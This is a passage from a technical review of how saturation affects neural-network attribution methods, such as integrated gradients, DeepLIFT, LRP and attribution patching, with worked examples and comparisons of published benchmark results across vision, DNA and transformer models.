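Defining the reference by its prediction still leaves choices to the user. The search needs its preference for smooth changes because small, invisible changes to an image can alter a network's prediction, and the scores were worse without it. The final image depends on how strongly the user sets that preference. The search may also stop before the prediction becomes uniform, and the credits are then for the change from the point where it stopped.

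An image that leaves the network undecided can't lie on the plateau of a confident prediction, so this reference should in principle avoid saturation. But the search for it starts at the input and follows gradients. If f were the logit in question, the gradient at x = 2 would be zero, so the search would not move and x would get no credit. Trained networks usually have small gradients on a plateau, so the search can start, but those gradients may be noisy.

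### An arbitrary setting or part of the question

Kindermans and colleagues regard the reference as an unspecified setting that determines all the credit. They warn that someone could deliberately manipulate an explanation by making simple changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a trustworthy explanation should not depend on anything that played no part in the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient method needs no reference, but in a flat region it can't show which input was responsible.

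*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* takes the opposite view, that choosing a reference openly is an advantage because it makes clear what the credits explain. It describes work by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. They explained the prediction for 2022 with three references:

| Reference | What the credits explain | Result |
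|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | why the prediction was 15.4°C and not 0°C | broad credit across the tropics and subtropics |
| Average for 1850–1880 | why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period | credit to land and mid-latitude oceans |
| 2025 | why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025 | small credits everywhere |

All three maps can be right because they explain different things. The Lorenz-63 experiments support this. The researchers used the system's equations to calculate what each type of method should give if the network had learned the physics perfectly. Excluding the z⁺-rule, attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation that used the same formula, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with calculations that used a different one. This shows that two methods can disagree strongly without either being wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the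 formulas also differ in other ways.

This second view is more convincing in principle. The credits of 1, 0.5 and 0 for f are all correct, and x's contribution can only be stated relative to some reference. But this defence works only for users who can describe the comparison they want and choose the reference to match it. Few people who ask why a network classified a photograph as a dog want a comparison with a black image. A user who accepts a software default of zeros has not chosen a comparison, and one who tries several references and keeps the most attractive heatmap is doing what Kindermans and colleagues warn about.

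*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends reporting the reference with every attribution. Reporting the network's output at the reference as well would help readers see whether the reference was on the same plateau as the input.

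## Experiments that compare the methods under saturation

Most experiments rank attribution methods by how much a trained network's output changes when high-scoring features are removed, because the correct attributions, which can be worked out for a toy network, are usually unknown for a trained one. These rankings do not separate errors caused by saturation from other errors.

A few experiments control saturation. They show that gradient × input assigns almost no credit in a flat region, and that integrated gradients can fail there too if the user takes too few steps. They don't settle how to credit two features when either alone is enough to produce the output, because researchers have counted incompatible answers as correct in their tests.

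### Erasing pixels from digits

In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST with a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels in each image, a fifth of the total, starting with the largest difference, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target digit over 1,000 images.

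DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did best, and using the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, with either 5 or 10 steps, did about as well as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholding errors are uncommon on MNIST. This inference is reasonable because integrated gradients corrects both errors and gradient × input corrects neither, so the two methods should have performed differently if the errors were frequent.

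The log-odds between two classes also equal the difference between their logits, so the measure leaves out any saturation in the final softmax. The experiment therefore ranks the methods but is weak evidence about how they handle flat regions, and RevealCancel's lead probably has another cause.

### Motifs in simulated DNA

The second experiment in the paper used artificial DNA. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif and whether it contained the TAL1 motif. They compared the credit for each likely motif with the strength of the match.

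With gradient × input, the credit jumped once the match reached a strength of about 7 on a log-odds scale and hardly rose after that, so weak matches could get far too much credit. This is the thresholding artifact in a trained network. On the task of detecting both motifs, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave zero or negative credit to a strong TAL1 match in a sequence that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. These results fit the earlier example of the minimum, in which both inputs are necessary but Rescale credits only one.

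The RevealCancel scores also fell into tiers, which Shrikumar and colleagues relate to the number of motifs in a sequence. When a sequence had several TAL1 motifs, RevealCancel divided the credit for the presence of TAL1 among them. Suppose the output rises by 1 with the first motif and then stays flat. A complete method that treats the copies alike gives a single motif 1, each of two motifs ½ and each of three ⅓. Someone comparing heatmaps across sequences could conclude that the motif mattered less in the sequence with three copies, though any one of them would have produced the full output.

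The simulation doesn't isolate saturation, because it controls what the sequences contain but not what the network learned from them. Still, the jump in credit and the missed motifs match errors with known causes.

### Removing n features at once

Ancona and colleagues proposed a more general test, *Sensitivity-n*. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ aᵢ (over the features in S) = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to 0)

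When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zero. When n is 1, occlusion satisfies it by definition. The two-input network at (1, 1) shows how saturation separates the methods:

| Method | Credit for one input; removing it changes the output by 0 | Credit for both inputs; removing them changes the output by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0, correct | 0, wrong |
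| Occlusion | 0, correct | 0, wrong |
| DeepLIFT | ½, wrong | 1, correct |
| Integrated gradients | ½, wrong | 1, correct |

Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the network behaves linearly. They therefore measured the correlation between the total attribution given to a set of n features and the change in output when those features are removed. They used 100 random sets of features for each n and averaged the correlation over 1,000 examples from each dataset. Their networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

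| Network | Where the methods agreed or diverged |
|---|---|
| All ReLU networks | LRP's ε-rule matched gradient × input |
| Digit networks with sigmoid or softplus units | LRP diverged from the other methods and failed |
| Most networks | DeepLIFT's Rescale rule closely matched integrated gradients |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with gates) for film reviews | DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients |
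| Fully connected digit network with tanh units | Gradient × input came closest to occlusion |
| Fully connected network for film reviews | All methods agreed, because the network was almost linear |

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell in every experiment as n grew. For one handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order from occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that some pixels mattered little individually because others remained, but that removing several together lowered the output, which is the two-input problem with more inputs.

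However, a correlation doesn't change when every input's credit shrinks by the same factor. In a network with one sigmoid unit, no bias and a zero reference, gradient × input and DeepLIFT both give each input a credit proportional to wᵢxᵢ. If the weighted sum is 5, the credits add up to 0.03 for gradient × input and 0.49 for DeepLIFT. Both methods would get the same score on this test, although saturation has removed almost all the credit from gradient × input.

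### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the networks' weights by hand so that the correct attributions would be known. Hao tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, but not DeepLIFT.

One network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d. It outputs "true" if the string contains an a with a b somewhere after it, or one of three other such pairs. The network counts the letters, and a gate lets a b into a second counter only if an a has already appeared. Each letter raises a counter by tanh(u), so increasing u saturates the counters further but barely changes the classifications.

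For the string "accb", only the a and the b matter. The table gives the outputs that Hao reports for "true". The credits follow from the published weights, with a reference of all zeros and an exact integral for integrated gradients:

| u | Output | Gradient × input, credits to a and b | Integrated gradients, credits to a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.24 and 0.31 | 0.49 and 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.00 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.15 |
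| 4 | 0.761 | 0.00 and 0.002 | 0.50 and 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.762 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.27 |

Gradient × input gives the "a" no credit at u = 1, because the gate is fully open and small changes to the "a" no longer affect the gate. At u = 8 it gives the "b" no credit either, and Hao found blank heatmaps. Integrated gradients gave non-zero credits even at u = 64. Because only u changes, while the task and string stay the same, this experiment isolates saturation better than any test on trained networks.

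Hao also found that integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps at u = 8, 16 and 64, although tanh(u) differs by less than 0.001 between them. Hao concluded that the intuition behind implementation invariance does not hold in practice. But this network multiplies the letters by u before using them, so raising u from 8 to 64 squeezes the same rise into a shorter part of the path and hardly changes the exact credits.

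Too few steps would explain the difference better. At u = 64, the gate opens when the input has covered 1% of the path. With 50 evenly spaced points, the first falls at 2%, after the gate has opened, and the estimated credits are 0 for the a and 0.19 for the b. This matches Hao's observation that the a loses credit as u increases. The estimates add up to 0.19, but the output is 0.762, so a completeness check would reveal the error.

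DeepLIFT does not need steps, but its result depends on how it treats the gate. At u = 8 or above, the 2016 rule for products would give the a and the b about 0.38 each, while treating the gate as a fixed weight would give all 0.76 to the b. In Hao's experiments, LRP treated gates as fixed weights and missed the first letter of each pair.

### Counting letters and matching brackets

Hao tested LRP separately on a simpler network that decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its one counter rises with each a and falls with each b, so every letter should receive credit. But when a string began with a stretch containing equal numbers of a's and b's, LRP gave zero credit to every letter in that stretch.

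Hao suspected that saturated gates were returning the counter to exactly zero. The gates have the value sigmoid(m), which gets closer to 1 as m grows. Hao varied m and ran LRP on 1,000 random strings, each with at least one such stretch:

| m | Average counter value where it should be zero | Accuracy | Strings in which LRP gave the stretch no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
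| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

This is good evidence for Hao's explanation, and it means LRP did worst on the networks that solved the task perfectly. But the fault differs from the one in the two-input network. Gradient × input gave the expected heatmaps, so the output still responded to small changes in the letters. LRP lost the credit because its shares depend on activation, and the counter's activation was almost zero. At m = 8 and above, the average counter value is also well below LRP's stabiliser of 0.001, so the stabiliser absorbs most of the relevance reaching the counter.

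LRP did much better than the other methods on a network that predicts the next closing bracket in a string such as "[([]". This network multiplies the inputs to its tanh units by large constants, so all its gradients vanish. The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients gave no credit to any bracket. LRP, which can pass credit back through a saturated tanh unit, picked out the matching bracket whenever there was one.

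The blank heatmaps from integrated gradients can't be exact. The score for a round closing bracket is 0 at the all-zero reference and about 0.76 when the last open bracket is round, so completeness requires the credits to add up to 0.76. Here, too, the sampled points probably missed the short part of the path where the output rises.

Hao also solved the letter-pair task with a second network, which tracks its current state instead of counting. On 100 random strings, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest credit until none of the pairs remained. The table shows the average share of the string removed, so lower is better:

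| Method | Counting network | State-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random removal | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did little better than chance on the other, although both networks classify every string identically. This test ranks the methods without varying saturation, but it shows that a good score on one network guarantees little about another. Someone with a trained network would not know which of these two networks it resembled.

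### Two patches, either of which is enough

For the two-patch test mentioned earlier, *Do Explanations Explain?* used a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The experimenters started with an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in the patches until either patch alone produced the same output as both together. They expected the two patches to receive equal credit, and measured the correlation between the two credits across images.

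A separate test used a patch with no effect on the output being explained and measured its share of the total credit. The two results belong together:

| Method | Correlation between the two sufficient patches, higher is better | Credit to a patch with no effect, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
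| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the saturation test by a wide margin, but it also gave heavy credit to the patch with no effect. This supports the paper's warning that a method may credit both sufficient patches only because it credits everything. DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, and integrated gradients also credited the patch with no effect, so their positive correlations are weak evidence that they handle redundancy well. Extremal Perturbation gave that patch almost no credit, but it tended to credit only one of the two sufficient patches.

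The correlation also doesn't measure whether the two patches get equal credit. If a method always gave one patch nine times as much as the other, the correlation would be 1 as long as the totals varied between images. Because the experiment holds the output roughly constant, a complete method that gives one patch more credit will tend to give the other less. If it gave the patches 0.51 and 0.49 in one image and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next, the correlation would be −1, even though the division would be almost ideal.

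The patches also don't make the gradient zero. Removing a whole patch leaves the output unchanged, but individual pixels can still have large gradients. The experiment therefore tests how the methods handle redundancy, a case where occlusion fails. The gradient's second place in the correlation column means little, because it gave the irrelevant patch the third-highest credit. The experiment didn't include LRP or DeepLIFT's own rules.

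### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer rankings don't separate saturation from other errors either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares heatmaps on several measures. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, pixel flipping removes pixels in order of credit, and maximum sensitivity measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. For LRP, the table uses the settings chosen for faithfulness to the network:

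| Method | Pointing game, higher is better | Pixel flipping, lower is better | Maximum sensitivity, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.727 | 5.29 | 1.273 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.699 | 4.91 | 1.262 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.834 | 4.43 | 0.745 |

The γ-rule scores best on all three measures, even though, unlike Rescale, it gives no credit through a ReLU that has switched off. Either such losses of credit were rare in these tests or the γ-rule's other advantages outweighed them. The LRP rules also had settings to tune, while Rescale has none. Sarpong and Commey add that a high score in the pointing game shows that a heatmap is plausible but not that it is faithful, since a network need not rely on the object that people would pick out.

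Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained small networks on logical formulas, whose answers are known, and added inputs that had no effect on the result. When A and B are both true, either one is enough to make "A or B" true, but "A and B" needs both. A method failed on an example if it scored any input needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. Many of the 14 methods, which included LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, did worse when several inputs were necessary than when one was enough.

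This suggests that the problem with the minimum may be at least as important in practice as the two-input problem. But the comparison is less strict for redundant inputs, because Schwenke and Atzmueller require credit for only one of two inputs that carry the same information. For each method, they also chose the treatment of negative scores that gave the fewest failures on the same measure, so the results show each method at its best.

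*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) instead defines a component's true importance as the change in the output when that component is removed. It uses artificial images, tables and time series built so that one component can be removed cleanly, and reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods. By this definition, if either of two components is enough to produce the full output, both have an importance of zero. Occlusion would therefore be exactly right in the two-input network, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would be wrong.

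Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an axiom for duplicate features, such as the same height in inches and in centimetres. If they remove one duplicate and enlarge the other to compensate, the remaining feature's score should stay the same. They argue that integrated gradients and SHAP fail when features are redundant.

However, this axiom also rejects reasonable answers in networks without saturation. In the linear model y = i₁ + i₂ at (1, 1), each input gets a credit of 1. Removing i₂ and raising i₁ to 2 gives i₁ a credit of 2, so the scores don't match. They would match if the axiom added the credit of the duplicate, i₂, to i₁'s instead of discarding it. Failing this axiom is therefore not evidence of a saturation error.

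Applied to the two-input network at (1, 1), the four standards require different credits:

| Source of the standard | What i₁ and i₂ should receive |
|---|---|
| *Do Explanations Explain?* | equal credit |
| Schwenke and Atzmueller | more credit for at least one of them than for any irrelevant input |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | 0 each |
| Sengupta and colleagues | 1 for whichever input remains after the other's removal |

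DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give each input a credit of ½, which meets the first two standards and fails the others. A benchmark score for redundant features is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which of these answers the benchmark scores as correct.

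## Saturated attention in transformers

GPT-2 and most later language models are *transformers*, networks in which units called attention heads carry information from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. When a head gives nearly all its weight to a single token, small changes in the components that caused this barely affect the output, so gradients assign those components almost no credit. Researchers have encountered this problem mainly when using gradients to find which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour.

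### Why concentrated attention leaves almost no gradient

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, which gives each of them a score sᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The derivatives of the weights are

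∂aᵢ/∂sᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and, for any other token j, ∂aⱼ/∂sᵢ = −aᵢaⱼ

If one attention weight is nearly 1, the others are nearly 0, and every derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is a product with a factor close to zero. Queries and keys affect the output only through the scores, so their gradients nearly vanish too. The value vector of the token with the large weight keeps its gradient.

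Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.99995, and its derivative with respect to that token's score is about 0.000045. Lowering the score to −10 reduces the weight to 0.000045 and moves nearly all the attention to the second token. The gradient predicts a fall of only 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009, which is over a thousand times too small. The gradient at −10 gives the same underestimate, because the weight changes steeply only where the two scores are close.

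*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule for when this matters. A token with a small weight a gets a large weight only after its score changes by about log(1/a). For the second token in the example, log(1/0.000045) is 10, the rise that would make the two scores equal. Smaller changes have little effect, so the tiny gradient is a fair guide to them. Lowering the first token's score from 10 to 5 reduces its weight by less than 0.007.

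### Attribution patching

Researchers often use *activation patching* to test whether a component matters. They run the model on two prompts, replace the component's activation in the first run with its activation in the second, and measure how the output changes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used pairs such as a prompt asking for Barcelona's country and another asking for Beijing's. Activation patching is occlusion applied inside the network, with the second prompt as the reference.

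Each test needs its own run of the model. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

n and n′ are the component's activations on the first and second prompts, L measures the model's behaviour, and the gradient comes from the first prompt. Attribution patching is gradient × input with the change from a reference in place of the input, and it fails in flat regions for the same reason. If the two tokens in the example have values of 1 and 0, the head's output equals the first token's weight. Patching a query so that the first score falls to −10 changes the output by −0.9999, but attribution patching estimates a change of −0.0009.

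Kramár and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Patching these components often changed the attention weights greatly, which is good evidence that saturation caused the low rankings.

Their correction recomputes the softmax. For a query, they combine the query from the second prompt with the keys from the first, calculate the new attention weights and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. They use a linear approximation only for the steps after the softmax. Those steps are linear in the two-token example, so the estimate of −0.9999 is exact. The same method works for keys, and correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

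The full method, AtP\*, also addresses a second cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if these effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate almost zero. AtP\* blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. But most of the improvement for the attention components in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt came from recomputing the softmax.

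This fix is convincing for queries and keys, but an earlier component that controls a head's attention still gets its credit through the ordinary gradient of the softmax. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects, because they expected users to confirm the top candidates by patching them. To check for components that AtP\* missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect.

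Activation patching is an imperfect standard because it gives zero credit to each of two heads when either alone is enough to produce the output, as occlusion does for the inputs of the two-input network. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that later components can compensate for a patched one and reduce its measured effect. A method can therefore agree perfectly with activation patching and still give no credit to a component that helped produce the output.

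### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the same approximation to the connections between components, called edges. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that EAP scores matched activation patching results only weakly, with an R² of 0.27. On average, EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. In the worst cases, the output curve was steep at the original activation and then became flatter, so the gradient overstated the effect. When a step instead starts in a flat region and leaves it, the gradient understates the effect.

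Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It runs the model on blends of the two prompts' input embeddings (the numbers that represent the tokens), mixed in different proportions. It then averages the gradients from these runs and multiplies the average by each edge's total change in activation. The reference is the second prompt, which they call the corrupted one. Five blends were usually enough.

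If the first score in the example rises evenly from −10 on the corrupted prompt to 10 on the original, five evenly spaced gradients give an estimate of −0.86. If it rises from −20 to 20, the estimate is only −0.28, because the steep part is a smaller share of the path. Five steps can therefore still miss most of the effect of a strongly saturated head.

More steps would not make EAP-IG equal to activation patching. The path changes every component at once, while activation patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the input alone. The edge's activation may also change unevenly along the path, so multiplying its total change by the average gradient can give the wrong effect. Suppose an activation u equals t², where t goes from 0 to 1 along the path, and the output is u². The output changes by 1, but the average gradient is ⅔, so the estimated effect is also ⅔.

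Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with activation patching's on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's estimation errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP better matched activation patching's ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG's advantage was in finding the most important edges, up to about the top 50.

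That was enough to improve the *circuits* built from these scores. A circuit is a subset of edges meant to explain a behaviour. It is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when all the other edges carry activations from the corrupted prompt. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. On the task of naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance than EAP's did at every circuit size.

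EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far patching moves the model's output probabilities from their original values. On the original prompt the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it takes gradients on blended inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes another advantage of the KL divergence, which is that researchers commonly use it to judge finished circuits.

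### Propagation rules for attention

LRP's basic rule covers weighted sums, but attention also needs rules for the softmax and for multiplying weights by values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. If R′ᵢ is the relevance that reaches weight aᵢ, the score behind it receives

Rᵢ = sᵢ(R′ᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

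This rule linearises the softmax at the actual scores, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* derives it directly from gradient × input. It therefore does not fix saturation. In the two-token head, half the output's relevance goes to the first token's value and half to its weight. Of that second half, the score receives only about 0.0002, and the rest goes to a hidden bias term.

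The implied reference is a score of zero, which has no special meaning for a softmax. Shifting the two tokens' scores from 10 and 0 to 0 and −10 leaves the weights unchanged but moves the small credit from the first token's score to the second's.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the hidden bias by noting that a softmax over N tokens still gives each a weight of 1/N when every score is zero. They treat normalisation layers, which rescale a list of activations to a standard size, differently. Linearising such a layer at its input would let the bias absorb over 99% of the relevance, so they treat the scaling factor as a constant. Yet the bias also absorbs over 99% of the relevance that reaches the softmax in the two-token head. They discuss vanishing gradients mainly as a concern for softmaxes outside attention, such as the one at a classifier's output.

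An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. No relevance then passes through them (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025), so CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance to the values and none to the queries or keys, whether or not the head is saturated. It can show which token's content the head used, but not why the head attended to that token.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing input tokens in order of credit. A method scores higher when replacing the least relevant tokens first and replacing the most relevant first give more different results. On next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient × input 0.18. Passing some relevance through the softmax may therefore help overall, even though AttnLRP's softmax rule passes very little when attention saturates.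 The experiment tested only credit for input tokens, so it does not show how well these methods predict the effect of replacing an internal activation.

*Relevance patching* does make such predictions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient. It holds constant the scaling factor in normalisation layers and the ratio of output to input at each activation function. In models that multiply two signals together, it also halves the credit so that the total doesn't double.

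The frozen ratio helps with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Its slope is −0.08 at an input of −1. If a patch raises the input to 1, the output rises by 1.00, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17. The ratio at −1 is 0.16, so relevance patching predicts a rise of 0.32. This has the right sign but is less than a third of the true effect, because the ratio is the average slope between zero and the original input and doesn't depend on the patched value. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would use the values from both prompts and predict the rise exactly.

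Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule that freezes the attention weights, but they did not use it in their experiments. Gradients therefore passed through the softmax as usual. The methods compare as follows on the two-token head, if the patch lowers the first score from 10 to −10:

| Method | Reference | What it linearises or freezes | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | second prompt | nothing | −0.9999 |
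| Attribution patching | second prompt | linearises everything after the patched activation | −0.0009 |
| AtP\* | second prompt | recomputes the softmax and linearises the steps after it | −0.9999 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | second prompt, reached by blending the inputs | averages the linear approximation along the path | −0.86 |
| Relevance patching, as tested | second prompt for the patched activation, zero for later activation functions | freezes normalisation factors and activation ratios, linearises the softmax | −0.0009 |
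| Relevance patching with the attention rule | same | also freezes the attention weights | 0 |
| AttnLRP | zero | linearises the softmax, freezes normalisation factors and activation ratios | none, because it divides up an output |

### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "John gave a drink to", with the recipient's name. The table covers the attention heads' outputs, the outputs of the fully connected layers, and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each cell gives attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

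| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching came closer in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The gains were generally largest in the residual stream and the fully connected layers, where the frozen normalisation factors and activation ratios apply most directly. The experiments did not test queries or keys, so they don't show that relevance patching finds the components that attribution patching misses when attention saturates. Relevance patching's agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study.

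Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They add a second-order term to attribution patching, which measures how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. The correction can also proceed in several smaller steps. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

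| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

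Integrated gradients here follows each head's activation from its original to its patched value while the rest of the input stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals the result of activation patching, so the remaining error of about 40% on Gemma-2-2B is surprising. The five-step correction approximates the same change differently and gives almost the same error, which suggests that too few steps is not the cause.

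The one-step correction helps little when the softmax is saturated. At a score of 10, the curvature is as close to zero as the slope, so the correction only changes the estimate for the two-token head from −0.0009 to −0.010. Five steps bring it to −0.86. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate. Here it would be 10, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

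Their evidence does not show that recomputing the softmax is unnecessary. They patched whole heads and parts of the fully connected layers, not individual queries and keys, and they left AtP\* and relevance patching out of the comparison because those methods work at a different level of detail. They did include GIM, which addresses a different bias in how gradients pass through the softmax. GIM was significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, though its designers meant it for finding circuits of edges.

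Attribution patching can agree well with activation patching on one model but poorly on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. In π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.089, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for a change to the direction in an instruction, but the true effect was negative.

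Measuring some effects exactly can reduce this risk. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a test on GPT-2. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors in the same direction on another. A few exact patches can therefore show which estimates need correcting, if the measured prompts are similar to those the researcher wants to explain.
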